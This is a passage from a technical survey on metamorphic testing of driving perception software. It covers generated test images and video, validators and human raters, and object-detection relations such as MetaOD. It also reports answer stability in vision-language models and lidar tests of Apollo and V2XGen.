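The team also tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with lidar, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser ran no red lights with the original images but 25 with the altered ones, and it hit three vehicles. For this test the validator also compared the shapes of traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians, but comparing shapes cannot detect a change of colour. The diffusion step preserved the traffic lights, but the small translation network then redrew the whole image and could have made a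 red lamp paler without changing its outline. Someone would need to check the lamps in those 25 cases before attributing the errors to InterFuser.

### Generated driving video

Some newer generators produce the whole video instead of repainting a simulator's images. These models learn from recorded drives to predict how a scene will look a moment later, given how the car moves. Baresi and colleagues object that they do not model physics reliably, so they can show collisions or skids inaccurately. This matters less in open-loop tests, which use fixed video.

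*AutoMT* used a generator of this kind in 2025. One model edited a single frame, for example by adding pedestrians, and the driving-video model VISTA then generated the next frames from the edited image and the car's speed. The 15 drivers who judged the networks' predicted motion also rated the realism of the follow-up videos on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.61, and 64.5% of the videos scored above the neutral midpoint.

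The low ratings had different causes. In one video, the editor had removed trees to make room for the pedestrians, which probably did not affect how the car should drive. Another showed a pedestrian where pedestrians rarely walk, which is a useful test because it is unusual but possible. A third was blurry and unnaturally smooth because of VISTA, the video model. A network that behaves differently in this video may be reacting to the flaws VISTA introduced and not to the yellow light the editor added. A tester can check this by having VISTA continue the unedited frame too and comparing the network's output on the two generated videos.

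### Validators that measure distance from the training data

People cannot inspect every generated image, so researchers have built automatic validators. The usual kind measures how far an image is from the training data. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The VAE rebuilds images less accurately when they are unlike the training data, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is far from that data.

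Riccio and Tonella compared two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with human judgement. DAIV sets its cut-off using a second set of images that clearly do not belong to the task, such as images of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle uses only the reconstruction errors on the training data, and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of those images, here 0.01%, would have errors above it.

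The images came from five test generators. DeepXplore changes brightness or covers parts of the picture, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of a generative network. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). Each generator produced 100 images for each of the first two tasks and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to draw everyday objects. Every image started as a "5" or a pizza, and the classifier under test misclassified all the resulting images.

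The study recruited 220 people online. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a class for it or said it showed nothing from the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of the remaining images that people considered valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that still had their original label.

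| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images on average, but many valid images no longer showed a "5". For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label. In the clearest case, the two assessors agreed on the validity of 74 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers and considered 67 of these valid, but only about six still showed a "5". The classifier had probably classified many of the others correctly, and the tool counted each correct answer as an error.

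This happens because the generators search for images that the classifier no longer labels "5", and gradually turning the 5 into a 6 is an effective way to produce one. Neither validator can detect the change, since a well-formed 6 is as close to the training data as a well-formed 5.

The validators also had trouble identifying invalid images, the task they were built for. They agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But the assessors considered most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have scored 88%, averaged the same way. Of the 95 images that both assessors rejected, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. All 29 were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected the 46 DeepJanus house numbers that people could read.

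On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. The training set is so varied that the VAEs had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. On handwritten digits, DAIV rejected many readable digits because their black backgrounds contained faint noise.

A validator that measures distance from the training data can also prevent testers from checking how a system behaves in unfamiliar weather. If the training data contain no fog, the validator may reject every foggy image, however realistic. Whether the system has to handle fog depends on its intended conditions, which the training data may not fully cover.

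### Human raters and their limits

For this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) relied on people alone in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They ran the same search with three kinds of generative network and had 364 people judge the results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the search with an older, adversarial network found 69 misclassified images when it used large steps. Both assessors considered 22 of these valid, and only 5 had kept their label. A diffusion model did much better. The search found 87 misclassified images, of which 54 were valid and 37 had kept their label. Even so, people did not confirm more than half of the errors the tool reported.

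Maryam and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are sufficient for handwritten digits, while diffusion models do better on complex photographs. Results also varied with the class of object. With the diffusion model and large steps, 63 of 73 misclassified pizza pictures were valid and still showed a pizza. Of 87 misclassified teddy bear pictures, people considered 82 valid, but only 46 were valid and still showed a teddy bear.

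Results for a whole image can also hide the loss of a single object. *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that combines diffusion with language models, lost the label in only 1 of 300 sampled images. In its driving images, the road remained in 98.9% of the cases on which the evaluators agreed, but pedestrians remained in only 84.6% (11 of 13 cases, so this figure is very uncertain). Such losses still matter when testing a pedestrian detector, because a detector that correctly reports nobody in the other two images would violate the relation.

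Human judgement is also an imperfect reference. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on the validity of only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, depending on the generator. The drivers who rated *AutoMT*'s videos had an agreement score of 0.27, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* measures uncertainty separately by counting how often people cannot decide whether the original label still applies. This seems better than discarding such images, since they may be the ones at the edge of the requirement.

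Baresi and colleagues had people judge their road validator in a similar way. They showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether both images had the same road. People reached a two-thirds majority on 87 pairs. The validator had accepted 3 pairs in which people saw different roads, and Baresi and colleagues reported this as a 3% error. But the tests used only accepted images, so the relevant error rate is 3 of the 51 accepted pairs, or about 6%. The validator had also rejected 16 pairs in which people saw the same road. Those mistakes waste computing time but do not produce false alarms.

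The need for human judgement brings back the oracle problem, this time for the inputs. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates test images from written requirements, acknowledges that nobody can state precisely when such an image is correct. The researchers independently examined random samples from each generator. Checking a sample still takes far less work than labelling every image, so metamorphic testing remains worthwhile.

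### Real recordings of the same place

Testers can record the same place in different conditions instead of adding artificial weather to images, so they do not need to check whether the weather is realistic. The ACDC dataset, for example, pairs road images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with images of roughly the same places in clear daytime weather.

Truth preservation is harder, because the two recordings come from different drives. The road and the buildings stay the same, but the cars and pedestrians change. A tester can therefore require a segmentation network to find the same road in both images, but cannot require a detector to find the same cars. Even the road may shift in the image if the camera's position differs. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is half a metre further to the left on the second drive, a lamp post 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and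 one 50 metres away by 10. The tester has to align the images or set a tolerance that allows for these shifts.

Paired recordings also can't replace generated images, because testers can't produce real fog of a chosen density at a chosen junction. They may be more useful for checking a generator. The tester adds artificial fog to the clear image, runs the network on it, and compares the output with that for the real foggy image of the same place. If the network works in the real fog but fails in artificial fog of similar density, the problem is probably the artificial fog.

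### What a violation count means

A violation can occur because the system is faulty, the follow-up image is invalid, or the relation is false. A relation may be false in general, like a rule that a car must keep its speed in snow. It may also be false for one image because the transformation changed that image's ground truth.

Even a small share of bad follow-up images, meaning those that are invalid or no longer have the expected answer, can account for most of the violations counted. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, and the network violates the relation on 4% of the good follow-up images and 60% of the bad ones.

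| Share of bad images | Genuine violations | False alarms | Total | False alarms as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 5% | 38 | 30 | 68 | 44% |
| 20% | 32 | 120 | 152 | 79% |

The network is the same in every row, but the number of violations more than triples. If *q* is the share of bad images, *w* the violation rate on them and *r* the rate on good images, the share of false alarms is

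*qw* / (*qw* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

The share of false alarms rises as the network improves. If the developers reduce *r* from 4% to 1% and 5% of the images are still bad, the tester finds about 10 genuine violations and 30 false alarms, so three quarters of the reports are wrong. Similarly, Riccio and Tonella found in an earlier study that images that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than those that fooled a poor one. An image generator that was adequate for testing the networks of 2018 may therefore be too crude for testing better networks.

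The tester can estimate the share of false alarms by inspecting a random sample of the violations. If 20 of 50 sampled violations are genuine, about 40% of all violations are genuine, give or take 14 percentage points. The sample has to come from the violations, not from all generated images, because bad images are much more common among the violations. In the second row of the table, 5% of the images are bad, but they cause 44% of the violations.

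Comparing several networks can help find the cause of a failure. If only one network fails on an image, the fault is probably in that network. If they all fail on the same image, the image should be checked. If they all break the same relation on most images, the relation should be checked too. This is only a rule of thumb, since networks with similar training data can share a weakness.

### The drone and the sun

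While testing the control software of autonomous drones in simulation, researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland found a case that does not fit neatly under any one cause. One of their relations was that a drone should behave the same way after they rotated its surroundings, since the rotation does not make a landing pad harder to land on.

The drone had trouble landing after some rotations because the researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun. The landing pad was in full light in the original scene, but in some rotated scenes a shadow fell across it, and the drone's vision system could not handle the shadow.

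This was a flawed test of rotation because the follow-up scene differed from the source scene in both orientation and lighting, while the relation covered only orientation. A tester who noticed this could have dismissed the violation as a false alarm and rotated the sun as well, and the drone would then presumably have landed without trouble.

But shadows on landing pads are ordinary, and a drone should still land when there is one. The follow-up scene was therefore a valid input, and the expected outcome was still correct. It was arguably also the more realistic of the two versions, because the real sun does not move when somebody builds a landing pad facing another way. The researchers fixed the weakness by giving the drone a vision sensor that was less sensitive to changes in light.

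## Relations for object detection in camera images

A detection test produces two lists of boxes, classes and scores, which may differ in length and order. Before comparing them, the tester needs a rule for matching boxes in the follow-up image to boxes in the source image, whereas in a steering test the tester just subtracts one angle from the other.

### Matching two sets of boxes

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the usual rule. The paper uses it to compare a robot's detector with copies of the same network with some neurons randomly switched off, but it also works for comparing one detector's outputs on two images. Two boxes match if they have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. An unmatched box in the first output is a missing object, and an unmatched box in the second is an extra object.

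Suppose a detector finds a car, a van and a pedestrian in a source image, and the tester then brightens the image slightly. Assume the top and bottom edges of the boxes stay in the same place, so only their horizontal positions matter.

| Object | Columns in source | Columns in follow-up | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100–200 | 110–210 | 0.82 | Match |
| Van | 300–420 | 300–420 | 1.00 | Match |
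| Pedestrian | 500–520 | none | – | Missing |

The loss of the pedestrian violates the relation. Suppose instead that the detector had reported the pedestrian 10 pixels further right. The car's box moved just as far and still matches, but the pedestrian's box is only 20 pixels wide, so its IoU falls to 10/30, or 0.33. The rule then counts one missing and one extra object, although the detector reported the pedestrian both times. Distant pedestrians are especially likely to cause such false alarms because their boxes are small. A change of class from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" also counts as one missing and one extra object.

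The rule from *UAMTERS* lets one box match several others, which can hide a lost detection. If two pedestrians have boxes 30 pixels wide and horizontally offset by 12 pixels, a single follow-up box halfway between them has an IoU of 24/36, or 0.67, with each. Both source boxes then have a match, although the detector now reports one person instead of two. To prevent this, the tester can match each box to at most one other and choose the pairs with the largest total overlap.

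*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) used one-to-one matching of this kind and then divided the total overlap by the number of boxes in the longer list. In the example with the lost pedestrian, this gives (0.82 + 1.00 + 0)/3 = 0.61. A tester who accepts any score above 0.5 would pass this pair, so for safety it is better to count missing objects separately than to average over the whole image.

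### Adding an object: MetaOD

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) describes MetaOD, a tool that adds an object to a photograph and requires every other detection to stay the same.

MetaOD first cuts objects out of other photographs, using a network that marks the pixels of each object. In the main experiment, it extracted 5,843 objects in 79 categories from 1,000 images in COCO, a large labelled collection of everyday photographs. MetaOD discards the smallest 90% in each category because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete.

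MetaOD then selects an object to suit the background. If the photograph contains birds, it picks the bird whose pixels most resemble theirs and scales it to their average size.

In the last step, MetaOD pastes the object close to an existing one, without letting it overlap any object already detected. Wang and Su chose nearby positions because these positions cause more errors. In a trial with 14,850 images for each method, nearby insertion caused 2,529 errors and random insertion 1,454. When an insertion causes an error, MetaOD also moves the new object towards the centre of the existing objects and keeps positions at which an error still occurs.

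If *o* is the inserted object and *x*′ the new image, the relation is

*D*(*x*′) without the detection of *o* = *D*(*x*)

MetaOD ignores the detection of *o* itself, because a badly blended object may be hard to recognise. Requiring the other boxes to match exactly would flag every box that moved by a pixel, so Wang and Su instead used a standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), which must be 100%. To calculate it, MetaOD treats the boxes from the source image as the ground truth and goes through the follow-up boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest. At each step it records how many of the boxes so far are correct and how many of the true boxes have been found.

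A missing object always brings this score below 100%, but an extra object may not. For example, if the source image contains one car, the detector might report that car in the follow-up image with a confidence of 0.9 and a second, nonexistent car with 0.6. The score stays at 100% because every true box has already been found when the calculation reaches the second car.

### What the 38,345 failures count

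Wang and Su tested four commercial services and four public detectors on 500 background photographs. Failures occurred on 38,345 of the 292,206 synthetic images (13.1%). The last column of the table is recalculated from their figures without the images made by moving an object.

| Detector | Images | Failures | Failure rate | Rate for insertion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 38,939 | 6,060 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
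| Google AutoML Vision | 18,655 | 2,738 | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 20,453 | 2,494 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | 13,280 | 1,515 | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| SSD MobileNet | 24,796 | 3,460 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| SSD Inception | 29,072 | 3,988 | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet | 70,754 | 7,442 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Faster R-CNN Inception | 76,257 | 10,648 | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| All eight | 292,206 | 38,345 | 13.1% | 10.2% |

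The recalculation matters because the published rate includes images that were counted only if they failed. MetaOD made ten insertions for each of the 28,282 objects that the detectors had found, which gives 282,820 images. The other 9,386 images in the published total exactly match the number of distinct failures that MetaOD found by moving objects, so the total includes moved objects only when they caused an error. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed.

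The failures are also not independent. MetaOD made an average of 73 images from each photograph for each detector, so one object that the detector barely recognised could account for dozens of failures. Wang and Su checked about 800 images by hand and found only missing or imaginary objects, no wrong classes or badly placed boxes. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD added a vehicle. The queries and computing time cost about $538, and nobody had to label an image. Wang and Su also retrained one detector on some of the failures.

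MetaOD treats the detector's output on the source image as correct, so it can attribute an error to the wrong image. If the detector mistakes a dustbin for a pedestrian in the source image but not in the follow-up, MetaOD counts the correct follow-up output as a failure.

### When an added object may change other detections

The relation assumes that adding a bird does not affect whether there is an elephant in the picture. If the bird covers part of the elephant, the elephant is still there but the detector has less of it to recognize, so MetaOD forbids overlap. The 2018 experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows how much this restriction matters. They moved a pasted object across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels and counted the positions at which their matching score for the other objects fell below 0.5. This happened at 20.6% of all positions, at 6.7% when the pasted object covered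 no more than a fifth of any other box, and at 4.5% when it covered none.

Shadows are harder to exclude. A real lorry in low sun may darken the cyclist next to it, and a detector could reasonably become less certain. A lorry pasted by MetaOD casts no shadow, so the cyclist's pixels stay the same and the relation still holds. However, no camera would record such a scene, and the test does not cover how the lorry's shadow would affect detection.

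Context can also make a change reasonable. Suppose an image shows a blurred grey shape on a desk, and somebody pastes a keyboard beside it. "Computer mouse" is now a better guess, although the shape is the same. A detector that used this clue would violate the relation on an object that even a person could not identify in isolation. The clue should make no difference for an object that is clear on its own, so a tester can restrict the relation to objects that scored well above the cut-off in the source image.

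Detectors also use context where they should not. In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' images, a detector labelled a cow's foot a "remote" when the cow was near a television. In another, a detector classed a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not help, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box as well corrected the class to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the class to "dog".

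The way detectors choose among overlapping boxes can also affect distant objects. Detectors usually generate many candidate boxes, keep the one with the highest score and discard its neighbours. If the pasted object causes the detector to lose one box, a neighbour that it used to discard may survive and displace another box in turn. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this partly explains changes far from the pasted object, and they also mention the sharp edges around it, which are rare in real photographs. A tester could check for the effect of edges by pasting a piece of plain background with the same outline. If the same detections disappear, the object itself was not the cause.

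### A naturalness score that measures similarity

Wang and Su argue that their synthetic images are natural by comparing edge histograms, which record how strong the edges in an image are in each direction. The histogram of each synthetic image overlapped with that of its background photograph by 98.0% to 98.9% on average, depending on the detector and the kind of insertion. The histograms of two random COCO images overlap by less than 50%.

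This score mainly measures how little of the image has changed, so the unaltered photograph gets the highest possible score. If the pasted object's edges make up 2% of the image's edges and replace about as many in the background, the overlap is at least 98%, whatever the object is and wherever it goes. A cow on a meadow and the same cow upside down in the sky would get about the same score. People would have to look at the images to judge whether they are plausible, as they did for the generated weather images.

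### Shifting and mirroring the image

To check a shifted image, the tester subtracts the shift from every follow-up box and matches the two sets as before, leaving out objects that the border cuts off. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) makes a similar exception for image captioning systems. Its method calculates how much of each object remains and does not check the ambiguous ones.

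Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each photograph on a slightly larger black background so that shifting it would not cut off objects. They shifted each photograph by zero or one pixel to the side and zero or one pixel down, which gave four versions. For each photograph, they then looked for the versions that gave the best and worst accuracy over the whole COCO validation set. They measured accuracy as average precision, with matches at an IoU of 0.5.

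| Detector | Unshifted | Worst versions | Best versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gaps are as large as the differences between competing detectors. An ordinary shift should cause a smaller loss, because the gaps are calculated using the worst version of every photograph, which no camera would consistently produce. The gap also grows with the number of versions to choose from. For RetinaNet it reached 21.5 points on 100 photographs when Manfredi and Wang allowed shifts of up to 15 pixels, which gave 256 versions of each photograph. Measuring the gap also requires human labels, unlike comparing the two sets of boxes directly.

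One cause is that detectors shrink the image in stages, for example by keeping one value from each block of two by two pixels. Shifting the image by one pixel changes which pixels fall in each block. When Manfredi and Wang added a slight blur before each shrinking step, the gap fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points for RetinaNet and from 6.4 to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports similar sensitivity to shifts of one or two pixels in programs that find text in photographs.

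Changing a model's design can remove most of its sensitivity to shifts, at least for classification. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), an ordinary vision transformer gave the same prediction for 91.4% of images after a random shift by whole pixels. A redesigned version did so for 99.5%, with only slightly lower accuracy (81.8% instead of 82.0%).

Mirroring an image can also introduce a small shift. In an image 640 pixels wide, a layer that keeps every second column keeps columns 0, 2, 4 and so on. After mirroring, those positions hold the original columns 639, 637, 635 and so on, so the layer keeps the odd columns instead. A box may therefore disappear from the mirrored image because of a one-pixel shift. The tester can check for this by shifting the source image by one pixel without mirroring it.

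### Moving and removing objects

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved single objects instead of the whole image and filled the gap with background texture. They tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Moving an object reduced the number of detections by 9.3% on average, and rotating it reduced the number by 30.2%. When the detectors failed, they mostly missed the altered object rather than misclassifying it.

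Replacing the background had a larger effect. Zlotnikov and colleagues took photographs with one labelled object and placed the object in scenes without other detectable objects. Misses rose by 90.2% for Deformable DETR, 158.6% for YOLO26M and 227.1% for Faster R-CNN, which therefore missed more than three times as many objects as before. The study counted misses using human labels, but a tester could run the same transformations without labels by checking that the predicted class stays the same and the predicted box moves with the object.

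Some of these images may be poor tests of a car's object detector. Rotating a vehicle while the street stays level rarely produces a valid input, and changing the background adds edges around the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also sorted unaltered COCO photographs by how often each object occurs in that kind of scene, and they report the same pattern of missed detections in these photographs.

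MetaOD's test can also be reversed by removing an object from the image, after which the detector should no longer report that object but should still report all the others. Wang and Su proposed this as future work, with a generative network to fill in the area where the object had been. *ROME* (2023) applied the idea to captioning programs, requiring the objects named after the removal to be a subset of those named before, and reported 9,121 errors. The relations for combined lidar scans in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* cover both insertion and removal and, unlike MetaOD, also require the detector to find an inserted object.

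The subset rule is too strict when the removed object was hiding something. If a tester removes a bus that covered most of a car, and the filled-in image shows a car there, the detector may correctly report it for the first time. Filling in the image can also add new objects. *ReMOVE* (2024) shows that diffusion models often replace the unwanted object with a different one instead of background. A detector that reports the new object is right, but it violates the relation. Removing a car may also leave its shadow on the road.

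A tester can change an object's state as well as its position. *TigAug* (2025) requires traffic light detectors to give the same output when it adds weather or camera effects. When it changes a light from red to green, the detector's reported state must change to match.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. If the answer is "yes" or one of four options, the tester only has to compare two answers instead of matching boxes. But the relation depends on the question. Mirroring a photograph should not change the answer to "Is there a ball?", but it may change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?"

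Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one side around to the other. At least one of eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. About 8% of the individual shifts changed GPT-4o's answer. Changes spread evenly at random would have affected about half of all images at least once, so the actual changes must be concentrated in a minority of images. Questions about counting objects were among the least stable. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shifts affected 31% of counting questions, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

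Newer models still change their answers when an image is altered. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting, padding or cropping the image changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer for 16% to 17% of images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used questions that required several steps of reasoning about a picture, and altered the exposure so slightly that the images looked nearly identical.

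| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equally accurate, but Claude's answers changed more than twice as often. In a test on robot images, Jung and colleagues traced a change in Qwen3-VL-8B's answer to a single word. The model generated the same text about both images until it produced "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and then predicted different actions. Models that generate words partly at random can also give different answers about the same image, so a tester should first ask the same question about the same image twice.

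Such tests are most useful where labels are scarce, such as under water. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applied them to two older models, CLIP and BLIP. A guided search for small sets of transformations exposed more wrong predictions than random selection did.

An answer that stays the same under every transformation is more likely to be correct, but it can still be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 71% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers stayed the same under all 27 changes to the image, and 88% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 78.7%, which implies that about 56% of the remaining answers were correct.

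## Relations for lidar and combined sensors

A lidar detector returns three-dimensional boxes, and a tester can match two sets of them in much the same way as boxes in two photographs. Making the follow-up input is harder because whether a point appears in the point cloud depends on where the scanner is and on everything between it and the surface. A tester who moves one car therefore has to change other parts of the scene as well.

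### How a scanner builds a point cloud

A lidar scanner sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 30 metres and back in 0.2 microseconds, so an echo after that time comes from a surface 30 metres away. The scanner turns this distance and the direction of the pulse into a 3D point, and records how strong the echo was. The Velodyne HDL-64E, an older scanner that sits on a car's roof, has 64 lasers spread over a vertical angle of 26.8 degrees and spins to cover the full circle. It has a range of up to 120 metres and measures more than a million points per second.

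The pulses leave at fixed angles, so the points spread out with distance. Suppose neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. On a surface 20 metres away, the points are about 7 centimetres apart horizontally and 14 centimetres vertically, so a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 87 points. At 40 metres both gaps double, and the same pedestrian returns about 22.

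Rotating the whole cloud around the scanner by an angle φ is simple geometry:

*x*′ = *x* cos φ − *y* sin φ, *y*′ = *x* sin φ + *y* cos φ

Rotating a lidar point cloud by an angle φ about the scanner's vertical axis doesn't change any point's height or distance from the scanner. No object moves in front of another, so a tester can require every detected box to rotate by φ. The rotated scene may still be an invalid input. After a rotation of 90 degrees, for example, the road runs across the car's path and the car is heading toward a house. If the system also uses a map, the tester has to rotate the map too.

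Shifting the whole cloud 2 metres sideways is less realistic, because no scanner could record the result. The lasers draw rings on the ground around the scanner, and after the shift those rings would surround an empty spot 2 metres to one side.

### Adding, moving and removing a car

An added car must hide whatever is behind it, so a tester has to remove the points it blocks as well as add the car's own. A car 1.8 metres wide and 10 metres away blocks a strip 5.4 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres. If the scanner is 1.8 metres above the ground and the car's roof is at 1.5 metres, a beam that just clears the roof has dropped to 0.9 metres at that distance. A pedestrian standing there should lose the points on the legs and keep those on the upper body.

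Guo and colleagues automated these corrections in V2XGen, their tool for testing cars that pool their sensor data. V2XGen takes one of 3,483 digital car models and looks for a place on the road where it doesn't overlap another object. It then uses ray casting, which follows each beam from a virtual scanner to the first surface it hits. The virtual scanner has the same beam pattern as the real one, so the new car gets the right number of points for its distance. V2XGen also deletes the background points that the new car hides and the parts of the new car that other objects hide.

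Removing a car is harder because the scanner never measured what was behind it. Deleting the car's points leaves an empty shadow on the road, which a detector might respond to. V2XGen rebuilds the road surface from the surrounding points and scans it with the virtual scanner. If the removed car partly hid another vehicle, the tool replaces that vehicle with a complete model of the same size. This works only for vehicles with a known bounding box, so an unlabelled bicycle behind the car stays missing. To move, turn or resize a car, V2XGen removes it, inserts a model instead, and adjusts the number of points to the new distance.

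Guo and colleagues compared these clouds with clouds from simpler methods designed for a single car. They used a distance score that compares how a neural network responds to real and synthetic clouds; lower scores mean more realistic data. After one change to a scene, V2XGen averaged 184.2 and the simpler methods 194.3. After three changes, the scores were 218.0 and 249.1, so flaws seem to accumulate in both cases, but more slowly with V2XGen. For each type of change, most of the 22 people who compared the clouds also preferred V2XGen's.

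### Random points around the road

The best-known metamorphic test of lidar software avoids most of these problems because it doesn't move any object. In 2018, Zhou and Sun's *Metamorphic testing of driverless cars* tested the perception software of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. This software was made for real cars, unlike the competition entries in DeepTest and DeepRoad.

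Apollo uses a detailed map to define a region of interest. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, this region covers the drivable area, including road surfaces and junctions. A filter removes the lidar points outside it, such as those on buildings and trees. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third component draws a box around each. Zhou and Sun tested these three components but not two later ones, which track obstacles from frame to frame and smooth out changes of class.

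Their relation follows from the purpose of the filter. Let *O* be the set of obstacles that Apollo reports for a recorded frame, and *O*′ the set it reports after the tester scatters a few random points outside the region of interest. Then

*O* ⊆ *O*′

This is an inclusion relation, so no obstacle may disappear. As Zhou and Sun put it, an insect 100 metres away and off the road should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car. The design implies a slightly stronger relation, because if the filter removes every added point, the network receives the same data both times and the two sets of detected obstacles should be equal.

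The source inputs came from a recording that Baidu engineers made in September 2017. Zhou and Sun tested the software with 10, 100 and 1,000 added points, drawing 1,000 frames at random for each number. They gave each added point a random position outside the region, a random height between the lowest and highest points of the frame, and a random echo strength. The tests took 6,000 runs of the software.

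| Points added | Frame pairs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the data. Cars, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles of unknown type all disappeared from Apollo's output in some frames, cars most often. Apollo stopped reporting three cars in one frame after 1,000 points were added, and a pedestrian in another after only 10 were added.

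Zhou and Sun describe the 2.7% as the probability that 10 stray points could make the car miss an obstacle on the road. Their test doesn't establish this, because it left out the tracker, which might retain an obstacle through a single bad frame. Running Apollo twice on each unaltered frame would be a useful control, but they don't describe doing so. If Apollo's output sometimes differed for identical data, part of the 2.7% would be unrelated to the added points. Such random variation could not explain the increase to 33.5%, because it would not depend on the number of points.

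### Counting obstacles instead of matching them

For simplicity, Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles in each set instead of checking the relation as written. They recorded a violation only if *O*′ had fewer obstacles than *O*. Suppose Apollo reports a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian in the source frame. In the follow-up frame, it reports the car, the cyclist and an obstacle where the road is empty. Both sets have three members, so the pair passes even though Apollo no longer reports the pedestrian.

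A drop in the number of reported obstacles always means that at least one has no counterpart in the follow-up, so the published rates are lower limits for violations of the inclusion relation. The rate of dangerous errors could still be lower than the published rates. For example, if Apollo reports a long lorry as two obstacles in the source frame and correctly as one in the follow-up, the test counts a violation. Matching the boxes one to one would find the lost pedestrian in the first example, but someone would have to look at the scene to know whether the source output was right.

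Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Apollo's developers on 10 March 2018. On 19 March the Apollo team confirmed the error, wrote that "it might happen" and suggested data augmentation as a remedy. On 18 March, the day before that reply, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun open their article with her death and point out that the Uber car carried the same type of scanner. But the car ran Uber's own software, which they had no access to, so their result is not evidence about the cause of the crash.

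### Stray points inside the lane

Stray points occur in practice. A draft ISO standard for testing automotive lidar includes "ghost points" and interference among the properties that testers should measure. How a driving system should respond to stray points depends on where they are. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment.

They first let the open-source driving software Autoware complete a simulated drive without interference, which they call the golden run. They then repeated the drive with a cluster of extra points in every lidar frame. When the cluster was about 30 metres ahead and beside the lane, the car drove as before. When it was nearer the middle of the car's path, Autoware treated it as an obstacle and planned to slow down. When it was close to the car and across its lane, the car stopped permanently.

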